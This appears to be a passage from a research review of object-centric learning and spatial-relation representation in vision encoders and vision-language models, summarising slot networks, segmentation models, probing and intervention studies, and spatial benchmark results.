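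The Object Scene Representation Transformer learns from several photographs of the same scene. According to *Object Scene Representation Transformer* (2022), a convolutional network encodes each photograph, and a transformer combines the results into one set of vectors, which the model groups into slots. To predict a new view, the decoder takes the starting point and direction of each light ray and predicts the ray's colour. Training compares these colours with those in a real image from the new viewpoint.

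Butlin and colleagues treated the model's task, predicting new views, as a reason to expect an organised representation. But the model extends an earlier one that performs the same task without slots. *Scene Representation Transformer* (2021) reports that this earlier model surpassed previous methods "without explicit geometric reasoning". Predicting new views therefore does not require a separate vector for each object, and any separation in the later model must come at least partly from its slots.

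### From simple shapes to photographs

On artificial scenes with a few simple shapes, slot networks separate objects almost perfectly. The table gives the adjusted Rand index as a percentage, leaving out the background:

| Network | Rendered solids (CLEVR6) | Flat shapes (Multi-dSprites) | Block shapes (Tetrominoes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
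| Separate vectors without Slot Attention | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Locatello and colleagues excluded one of five training runs from the score of 99.5 because it had divided the images into stripes. The model in the last row also outputs a fixed set of vectors, but it computes them with an ordinary feedforward network. Its low scores show that giving a network separate vectors is not enough to make it separate objects.

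Colour makes these scenes easier. When all the flat shapes were white on a black background, Slot Attention scored 69.4. It still scored 98.5 on greyscale versions of the rendered solids, where shading and brightness remain.

Slot Attention had much more trouble with more realistic images. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), Seitzer, Horn and colleagues tested it on scenes from the MOVi datasets, which place scanned real objects on detailed backgrounds. Slot Attention did about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks. They suggest that a network can quickly reduce its pixel error by matching colours, which identifies objects only if each object has a distinct colour.

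DINOSAUR uses Slot Attention but reconstructs the patch embeddings of a pretrained DINO model instead of pixels. Patches of one object tend to have similar embeddings even when their colours differ, so dividing the image by object makes the reconstruction easier. DINOSAUR did well on the MOVi scenes and was, according to its designers, the first fully unsupervised object-centric network to work on unrestricted photographs.

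Further experiments showed that the improvement came from the new target. When a network had a pretrained encoder but still reconstructed pixels, its masks were stripes. A convolutional encoder trained from scratch to reconstruct DINO's embeddings did about as well as a pretrained one. Embeddings from a masked autoencoder also worked as targets, with a foreground ARI of 37.7% on photographs from COCO, compared with 40.9% for DINO. This is further evidence that masked autoencoders encode some information about objects, which Li and colleagues found hard to decode.

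Slots may therefore reflect organisation that the pretrained model already contains. Seitzer and colleagues tested this by clustering DINO's embeddings without any slots. The clusters matched objects better than the slots of networks trained on pixels did, but less well than DINOSAUR's slots. The encoder seems to supply much of the grouping, and Slot Attention improves it.

Later networks mostly keep this arrangement. SPOT, VideoSAUR and SlotContrast all apply slots to a frozen DINOv2, as *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) describes. SlotContrast also trains slots to follow the same object from one video frame to the next, according to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

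Photographs remain difficult for these networks. A common measure, mean best overlap, compares each real object with the mask that fits it best, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026), a DINOSAUR model based on DINOv2 averaged 28.4% on COCO, and FT-DINOSAUR, which also adjusts the encoder during training, averaged 36.1%.

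### What a slot contains

A slot does not always correspond to one object. Most slot networks use a fixed number of slots, and Seitzer and colleagues found that this number affects whether an object stays whole. If a scene contains a mug, a book and a desk, a network with two slots has to put at least two of them in the same slot, while a network with ten may give the mug's handle its own slot. Extra slots cause fewer problems in simple scenes, where Slot Attention usually learned to leave them without an object. *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed number of slots, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) studies how to merge them.

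The decoder also affects how a network divides a scene. DINOSAUR's simpler decoder processes each slot independently and separates individual objects fairly well. A more powerful transformer decoder reconstructs the patches one after another, using all the slots and the patches it has already produced. Its masks fit objects more closely, but it tends to put several objects of one category into the same slot. Two mugs might then share a slot, which would meet the requirement to group each mug's parts but not the requirement to individuate the mugs.

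A slot that holds exactly one object may still not include the object's position. Simple decoders need each slot to specify where its object belongs in the image, but a decoder with access to other information about the image does not. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) uses this difference to learn slots that stay the same when an object moves. Such slots help to recognise an object across frames, but they cannot on their own represent that a mug is to the left of a book.

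The high scores also overstate how completely these networks separate figure from ground. Slot Attention typically spreads a uniform background over all its slots, but the foreground scores leave out background pixels and so don't measure this. In one set of five training runs, only one network learned to give the background its own slot. The masks also do not represent border ownership. Where the mug meets the book, one mask ends and the other begins, so the boundary belongs equally to both. A slot might contain information about which object is in front, but a mask score would not measure it.

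### The case for segmentation models

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models have largely achieved the field's original aim of isolating objects. These models learn from example masks to outline whatever objects an image contains. The paper compares two of them, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), with slot networks on the MOVi scenes, which contain 3 to 10 objects each in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

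| Model | MOVi-C: ARI | MOVi-C: best overlap | MOVi-E: ARI | MOVi-E: best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models were not trained on these scenes. SAM was trained on 11 million images but HQES on only 151,000, so HQES's advantage does not depend on a very large training set.

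Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to cut out each object, place it on a grey background and encode it separately with CLIP. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds can mislead a classifier about the kind of bird, CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 83.6% to 96.0% with HQES masks and to 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR masks.

These gains depend on choosing the right object, because separating the objects in an image does not determine which one to classify. For the main results, Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose the mask, which they present as a way to measure the quality of the representations, not as a practical method. When they chose the mask without the label, accuracy on Waterbirds was only 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, another test, accuracy fell from 91.9% without masks to 88.6% with masks chosen this way.

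One could reply that segmentation models learn from masks, while slot networks discover objects without them. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to exclude such help and point out that infants also learn from motion and depth, not just still images. The difference matters for understanding how a system could discover objects for itself, but it matters less for RPT-2, which concerns what a system represents rather than how it learned to do so.

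The greater weakness for RPT-2 is that encoding each object alone produces a set of separate object representations rather than an integrated scene. The mug's vector contains nothing about the book, and only the masks record where the two objects were. The segmentation model's own internal state may be better organised, but accurate masks do not establish this.

### Reasoning and generalisation

Rubinstein and colleagues also complain that there is little evidence for the promised benefits of object-centric learning, such as learning from fewer examples. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They created images of objects with different combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, and set aside 20% of the combinations for testing. They trained the networks on many,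 some or few of the remaining combinations, making the test easy, medium or hard.

A small transformer answered questions about each image from either DINOv2's 256 patch embeddings or the seven slots of a DINOSAUR based on DINOv2. The table gives its accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex, the image set where slots helped most:

| Question-answering network | Representation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
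|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Patches | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Two layers | Slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| Five layers | Patches | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Five layers | Slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Slots gave the two-layer network a clear advantage, but the five-layer network could get much the same information from the patches. In the other two image sets, slots changed the two-layer network's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, and the five-layer network's by between −3.5 and +0.4. Slots also helped more when there were fewer training images. They therefore mainly improve efficiency, as expected if they make information about objects easier to read without adding to it.

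When Kapl and colleagues reduced the patches to seven vectors by clustering or with a learned attention layer, the results were generally worse than with slots, so having fewer vectors does not explain the advantage by itself. The comparison is not quite even, because the slot networks had extra training on images from each set before the question-answering began.

Even a perfect separation of objects does not guarantee generalisation. Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object instead of an image representation. After the easy training on CLEVRTex, it almost always answered questions about new combinations correctly, but after the hard training it struggled to reach 80%. So a system that fails on new combinations may still have an organised representation that its later stages have not learned to use.

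Singh and colleagues tested slots on photographs by using them as the visual input to vision-language models. With the language model Qwen2-7B, seven slots from the DINOv2-based DINOSAUR gave 66.2% accuracy on general questions, compared with 74.9% for DINOv2's 196 patches and 45.8% for random noise in place of an image. Slots also did worse on SugarCrepe, where representing objects separately should help because the model has to choose between a correct caption and one that, for example, swaps the properties of two objects. The model chose correctly 78.2% of the time with slots and 88.1% with patches. Reducing a photograph to seven vectors may discard details the model needs, and Singh and colleagues did not compare the slots with seven vectors of another kind.

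Singh and colleagues agree with Rubinstein and colleagues that how well a network finds objects is a poor measure of how useful its representation is. FT-DINOSAUR's masks fitted objects better than those of the DINOv2-based DINOSAUR, but a model with a smaller language component answered 61.0% of general questions correctly using FT-DINOSAUR's slots, compared with 63.8% using DINOSAUR's. They report a slightly negative rank correlation between finding objects and answering questions, although they calculated it from only four networks.

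Their most relevant test for integration measures which slots an answer depends on. They scored each correct answer by how well the slots' masks covered the objects in the question, and counted wrong answers as zero. They then repeated the calculation using only the slots to which the answer was most sensitive. With Qwen2-7B, the score for SPOT fell from 41.5% to 15.1%, and the other slot networks showed similar drops. Sensitivity is only an approximate measure of influence, and some questions require context from elsewhere in the image. But the size of the drop suggests that information about an object is often spread over several slots, so even if a slot's mask fits an object, the model's answer about that object may not come from that slot.

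## Spatial relations between objects

A network that represents a mug and a book as separate objects must also represent where they are relative to each other. The position code of each patch is not enough, because "left of", "behind" and "inside" describe pairs of objects. To work out these relations from positions, the network must keep track of which position belongs to which object.

Suppose an image has ten columns and a summary vector contains only the sum of the objects' column numbers. A mug in column 2 and a book in column 8 give 10, and swapping them still gives 10. If the network instead keeps the two column numbers separate, as m for the mug and b for the book, b − m is 6 before the swap and −6 after it, so the sign shows which object is on the left.

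### Comparing objects inside an encoder

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same, which is one of the simplest relations. In their easier task, an image contains two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the model must answer "same" only if both properties match. In the harder task, four objects form two pairs, and the model must judge the relation within each pair and then say whether the two relations are the same. For example, a pair of red squares matches a pair of blue circles, because the objects within each pair are identical.

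Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on these tasks. CLIP and DINOv2 were correct on at least 97% of new test images. To see how, the researchers measured how much of each attention head's attention stayed within an object. In the first half of CLIP's layers, an object's patches attended mostly to one another. Attention then moved to the other object in the pair and, in the harder task, to the other pair.

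The researchers used two interventions to test what these stages contribute. In the first, they located the part of the internal vectors that held an object's colour and replaced it with the colour from another image. If a red square and a blue square both become red in the vectors, the model should answer "same". This worked in the early layers, and they could change the colour without disturbing the shape. It stopped working from layer 5 onwards, presumably because the model had already made its comparison.

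The second intervention targeted the relation between the objects. In the harder task, a linear probe could decode whether a pair was "same" or "different". Adding the probe's "different" direction to the representation of two identical objects made the model treat them as different, whatever their colours and shapes. Adding the direction that already matched the pair's relation had little effect. The intervention worked reliably only at layer 5, although the probe could still decode the judgement almost perfectly in later layers, so the relation remained decodable after the model had stopped using it.

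The comparison was only partly abstract. It still worked when the researchers replaced both objects' colours or shapes with sums of familiar ones, but it failed when they used random vectors instead.

Transformers trained from scratch did much worse, and Lepori and colleagues used them to distinguish two possible causes of failure. They tested one extra training objective that encouraged the model to store colour and shape in separate parts of its vectors, and another that encouraged attention to move from within objects to between them. The table gives accuracy on test images, where guessing scores 50%.

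| Extra objective | Two objects | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% |

Either objective was enough for the easier task, but the harder task required both. A model can therefore fail because it represents the objects poorly or because it does not compare them properly.

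These interventions are good evidence that a network without recurrence can represent and use a relation. They are weaker evidence about pretrained encoders in general, because the models had extra training on the relation, and the original DINO model did not show the same stages in the harder task. The objects also fitted neatly into one patch or four, so the models hardly had to segregate or group anything. The relation tested was sameness, which is not spatial, so the result does not show that these encoders represent "behind" or "inside".

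### Depth, surfaces and viewpoints

To represent that the mug is in front of the book, an encoder needs some information about depth. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) proposed that an encoder with three-dimensional awareness should represent the structure of the visible scene and represent the same surface consistently from different viewpoints. They tested frozen encoders on both criteria and found several limitations.

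More recent encoders do well on the first criterion. *MuM* (2025) reports that a linear probe on DINOv3 estimates depth with a typical error of about 0.34 metres in indoor scenes and 2.63 metres in street scenes. A more complex probe estimates which way each surface faces, with a typical error of 22.5 degrees. MuM is an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches across several views of a scene. It did better than a masked autoencoder on these tests but worse than DINOv3, so training on several views is not necessary for good depth information. However, a probe can predict depth fairly well from an untrained transformer, so these errors do not show how much the encoder has learned.

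For the second criterion, researchers check whether an encoder gives similar vectors to the same point in two photographs from different angles. A match doesn't establish that the encoder represents where the point is, because it could match the mug's handle across views just by recognising handles. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) likewise cautions that neither depth nor consistency across views is necessarily the best measure for comparing different families of models.

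Depth information also does not ensure that a model can reason about a scene's layout. *The 3D-PC* (2024) tests both depth order and perspective taking, which requires working out what is visible from another position in the scene. People were nearly perfect at the basic perspective task, while most networks were near chance. *The 3D-PC* concludes that current training suits learning basic three-dimensional properties but not reasoning about them as people do. A depth map records distances from the camera, whereas the perspective task requires relating two other positions to each other and to whatever stands between them.

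### Photographs that change only the relation

Tests of vision-language models often keep the objects the same and change their arrangement. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduces the What'sUp benchmark, in which one photograph shows a dog under a table and another shows the same dog on top of it. A model that recognises the dog and the table but relies on their usual arrangement will get one of the two wrong.

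All 18 models that Kamath and colleagues tested did poorly. One version of BLIP came close to human accuracy on ordinary questions about images but scored only 56% on this test, compared with 99% for people. The researchers found little reliable information about spatial relations in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images. Giving more weight to captions with prepositions did not solve the problem.

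Current models can do far better. The base model in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) answered 95.6% of What'sUp questions correctly in a yes/no format. Yes/no answers are easier to guess than a choice among several captions, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examined pairs of photographs in which one object stays almost exactly in the centre while the other changes sides. Even a representation that mixes the two positions can distinguish these photographs. For example, if a chair is always in column 5 and a pillow is in column 2 or column 8, the sum of their columns is 7 or 13. Probes on a single summary vector scored between 0.770 and 0.990 on these pairs, which shows that the vector records where the moving object is, but it need not link each object to its own place. A stricter test would swap the two objects, which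 leaves the sum unchanged.

### The source of left and right

A vision-language model could get left-right information from the content of the patches, the encoder's position code, or the order and position numbers of the patches when they enter the language model. Flipping the image changes all three. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed them one at a time without altering the pixels.

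The main edit mirrors the encoder's column numbers. In a grid with columns 0 to 13, each column w becomes 13 − w. A mug in column 3 and a book in column 9 then carry the codes for columns 10 and 4, which place the mug to the right of the book. After this edit, three models from different families answered as they did for the flipped image on 84.3% to 93.2% of left-right questions. Mirroring the language model's own column numbers changed at most 2.8% of answers to questions that the model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

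The figures are high partly because there were only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changed an answer produced the "mirrored" one. Shifting the code by half the image's width also changed most answers. Cui and colleagues therefore compared random rearrangements of the code that reversed the order of the two objects with others that kept it. The reversing ones changed more answers, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points. The answers thus tend to follow the objects' order in the encoder's position code, although scrambling the code also does general damage.

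This experiment shows where the positions come from, but not where the model computes the relation. The models' remaining errors suggest that this later step is sometimes missing, because in most of them the model gives the same relation whichever object the question is about. If a model outputs both that the mug is left of the book and that the book is left of the mug, it may have located one object without relating it to the other.

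### Binding errors and position-based indices

Vision-language models also make errors that resemble failures of binding. Huang and colleagues note that these models become noticeably less accurate when a scene has many objects, especially if the objects share features. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell and colleagues argue that the binding problem explains many of the models' failures at counting and other tasks with several objects. They compare these failures to the limits of rapid feedforward vision in people.

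A model could avoid such errors by using location as a tag, or index, for each object's features. To find the colour of a square, it would look up the index attached to "square" and then the colour attached to that index. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found such a scheme in vision-language models, with position-based indices that do not depend on what the objects are. They traced binding errors directly to failures in this scheme.

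Interventions by other researchers support a role for such indices. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models add a "spatial ID" to the internal vector for an object's name. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of the work, editing this ID can reverse an answer about left and right. A simple linear function of the position codes explains most of the variation in the IDs.

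*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found two signals for the order of objects, a main one from the vision encoder and a secondary one that forms in the language model. Strengthening these signals corrected binding failures on natural images. In those cases the model had the necessary information, but the signal was too weak to determine the answer.

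An index based on position should work best when objects are well separated in the image. The mug and the book overlap in the image, so a model would also need depth or border ownership to tell which is in front.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, examined when information of this kind begins to affect the answer. They asked ten open models which quarter of an image contained an object. For each quarter q, they calculated the average internal vector C_q at the object's name, then changed the vector h for a particular image:

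h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

The number α sets the size of the change. The change had almost no effect on the answer in early layers, even though the vectors there already contained the location. In middle and later layers, it moved more answers to the target quarter than a random change of the same size did. The largest difference under the basic prompt was 32.5 percentage points, in Janus-Pro-7B.

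The effect also depended on the wording of the question. When Wang and Xu told the models to think step by step, the effect at the object's name disappeared or nearly disappeared in eight of the ten. Asking the models to describe where they saw the object restored it. But they measured the effect on the model's first word after the prompt, and a model that reasons aloud gives its answer later. In three models, the same edit still favoured the target at the point where the model gave its answer.

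The edit's effect on the next word also did not always carry over to a full response. Under one prompt, the edit affected Janus-Pro-7B most, yet editing that model while it wrote complete answers did not change its accuracy. Because a quarter of the image is a location, these results concern the use of positions more than relations between objects.

### Scores on spatial benchmarks

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, one of the best-known tests of spatial layout. It has more than 5,000 questions, on topics such as distances, directions, routes and room sizes, based on 288 videos of real interiors. People averaged 79% on a subset of 400 questions, 33 percentage points above the best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

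The average combines accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a score for measurements. For each measurement, the benchmark sets ten limits on the relative error, from 50% down to 5%, and gives a tenth of a point for each limit the answer stays within. If the true distance is 2 metres, an answer of 1.64 metres has an error of 18%, which is within seven of the limits and scores 0.7. People answered 94% to 100% of questions about layout and the order of events correctly, but their advantage over models was much smaller in measurement. A model could therefore match the human average by estimating distances well, even if it understood layout less well than people do.

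Models trained for spatial tasks have come close to that average. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports 68.8, and *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3. SpatialMind adds a separate network for three-dimensional geometry, so its score is weak evidence of what an ordinary vision encoder represents. Specialised training may also transfer poorly, since specialised spatial models did worse than general ones when tested in *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026).

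*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) shows how much scores vary between questions. It tested several models on 500 questions in six groups, three of which appear here with the overall result:

| Model | Relative position | Depth | Distance | All six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.8% | 91.6% | 27.4% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.6% | 97.6% | 33.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90.4% | 81.9% | 28.6% | 60.4% |

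Each group has about 83 questions, so the models' scores on relative position differ by only one or two answers. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the others, but it had no clear advantage on relative position and did poorly on distance.

Current models differ more when they have to act. In the interactive three-dimensional tasks of *SpaceAct* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.1, GPT-6 Astra 65.0 and Gemini 4 Argon 42.1, while random valid moves scored 3.2. These tasks also require exploration and planning, so poor perception may not be the cause of a low score.

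People still score much higher than models, at least slightly older ones. On the varied tasks of SpatialGen-Bench, introduced in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people found the inconsistency 79% to 87% of the time, depending on the number of labelled candidates, while GPT-5 never reached 40%.

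### Relations in the picture and in the scene

In most photographs, a model can answer questions about the scene by comparing shapes in the flat image. For example, the taller shape usually belongs to the taller object. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) uses rendered scenes of simple solids in which such a cue is right exactly half the time. The questions cover five relations: which object is closer, which is taller, whether two objects touch, whether one lies between two others, and whether one would fit through a gap.

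In one scene, a cube measures 1.12 units wide on the ground and would fit in a gap of 1.85 units. The cube is closer to the camera than the gap, so in the image it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. All three answered correctly when given a map of the scene from above.

Dan measures this tendency by subtracting a model's accuracy when the cue is wrong from its accuracy when the cue is right. On medium-difficulty scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% with a correct cue and 61.0% with a misleading one, a gap of 35 points. Across all difficulty levels, the three models were right 76% to 86% of the time, with gaps of 18 to 37 points.

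Some of the gap has other causes. Every misleading item about touching involves an object that hides the contact, and the models used a looser definition of "between" than the benchmark's. Without these two relations, the gaps were 7 to 29 points. The models also used little reasoning. More reasoning narrowed the gap on the fitting questions for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did not close it.

When Dan gave the models the objects' ground coordinates and defined each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly. Giving them exact pixel measurements and camera depths also removed most of the gap on the fitting questions. The main difficulty is therefore working out the objects' layout from the picture.

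To see what layout the models recover, Dan had them draw each scene from above. On his scale, 0 means the drawing copies positions from the picture, and 1 means it reproduces the true ratio of depth to width. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 and 0.12 on the medium and hard scenes, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.60 and 0.63. People also correct the picture only partly, and Dan places Claude Opus 5.5 near the level reported for them. All three models mostly got the order of depth right. A layout with the right order but compressed depth is enough to show that the mug is in front of the book, but it can lead to wrong answers about whether something fits.

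### Explanations for wrong answers

A vision-language model may answer a question about a spatial relation incorrectly because its image encoder does not represent the relation, because its language model does not use the information from the encoder, or because patterns learned from text override the image. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's answer with what can be decoded from its internal vectors and with the answer it gives without the image.

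*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The full models did much worse than the readouts, often near chance. Probes could recover the visual information about equally well throughout the model, so it had not been lost. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. Further training of the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projector, which suggests that the language model is the main bottleneck.

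The comparison favours the direct readout, because the experimenters choose which vectors it compares, while the language model has to infer them from a question. The tasks also concern points and surfaces more than relations between objects. The language model is also not always the weaker part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disrupted the exchange of information between patches in three CLIP-based models and found that the language model could largely compensate for the disruption.

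Dan's experiments on two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, come closer to testing relations. A linear probe on the language model's internal vectors recovered each object's position on the ground, but the maps the models drew retained only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width. The models may represent the layout without using it, or the probe may have worked out the layout itself from picture measurements in the vectors, since it did only about as well as a probe given exact measurements from the flat picture.

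Interventions provide better evidence that models leave some information unused. Dan describes work by Zou and Marttinen, who found that depth order could still be decoded when a model gave the wrong answer. Writing the decoded depth back into the model's representations of the objects corrected some of the answers. Dan obtained the same result on his own scenes. The models could evidently use depth information once it was strong enough, so at least some of their errors do not come from an encoder that fails to represent depth.

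To test how much a model relies on expectations learned from text, researchers replace the image with a blank one. Cui and colleagues summarise a study that did this with 14 models. In every capable model, answers about left and right depended on the image, while answers about above and below came largely from prior expectations. Such expectations help with vertical relations because lamps usually stand on tables and shoes usually lie under them, but few objects are usually to the left or right of others. Depth could be decoded from the models, but they used it in the wrong direction.

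In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was right about "in front of" 93% of the time, but about "left of" only 76% and "right of" 83%. The paper suggests that a model can often guess "in front of" from words that usually occur together. Claude's perfect score on "behind" means little because the test had only three examples of it. Models can also answer from habit despite a visible change. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known visual illusions, and many models gave the same answer as before.

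The evidence therefore supports different explanations for different relations. For left and right, the models use information from the encoder's position code, though they sometimes fail to relate the two objects. For above and below, patterns learned from text play a larger role. For depth, some models encode more information than they use, but it is unclear how much of the layout they infer beyond what the two-dimensional image provides.

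### Drawing relations

Image generators once seemed to offer further evidence that AI systems do not represent spatial relations. In 2022, Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman showed people images that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had produced from descriptions of simple relations, such as one object being in or on another. People judged that only about 22% matched their descriptions.

That result comes from a system several generations old. Newer generators can also take an image as input and answer a question about it by drawing. GPT Image 2 scored 54.5 on SpatialGen-Bench this way, somewhat below GPT-5.4, which answered in text, and far below people. On the benchmark's spatial understanding part, GPT Image 2 scored 47.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 44.3. These scores cannot be compared with the 22% because the tasks differ.

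Generation is weak evidence about perception in either case. A system that draws from a description starts with words, so it has no scene to perceive. It may put the book in front of the mug because it misread the sentence, or put the mug in front because its training images usually showed that arrangement. A generator that starts from an image has to perceive something, but a wrong drawing could still come from the stage that produces the pixels. Only a test of its internal state after it has processed the image could distinguish a failure of perception from a failure of drawing.
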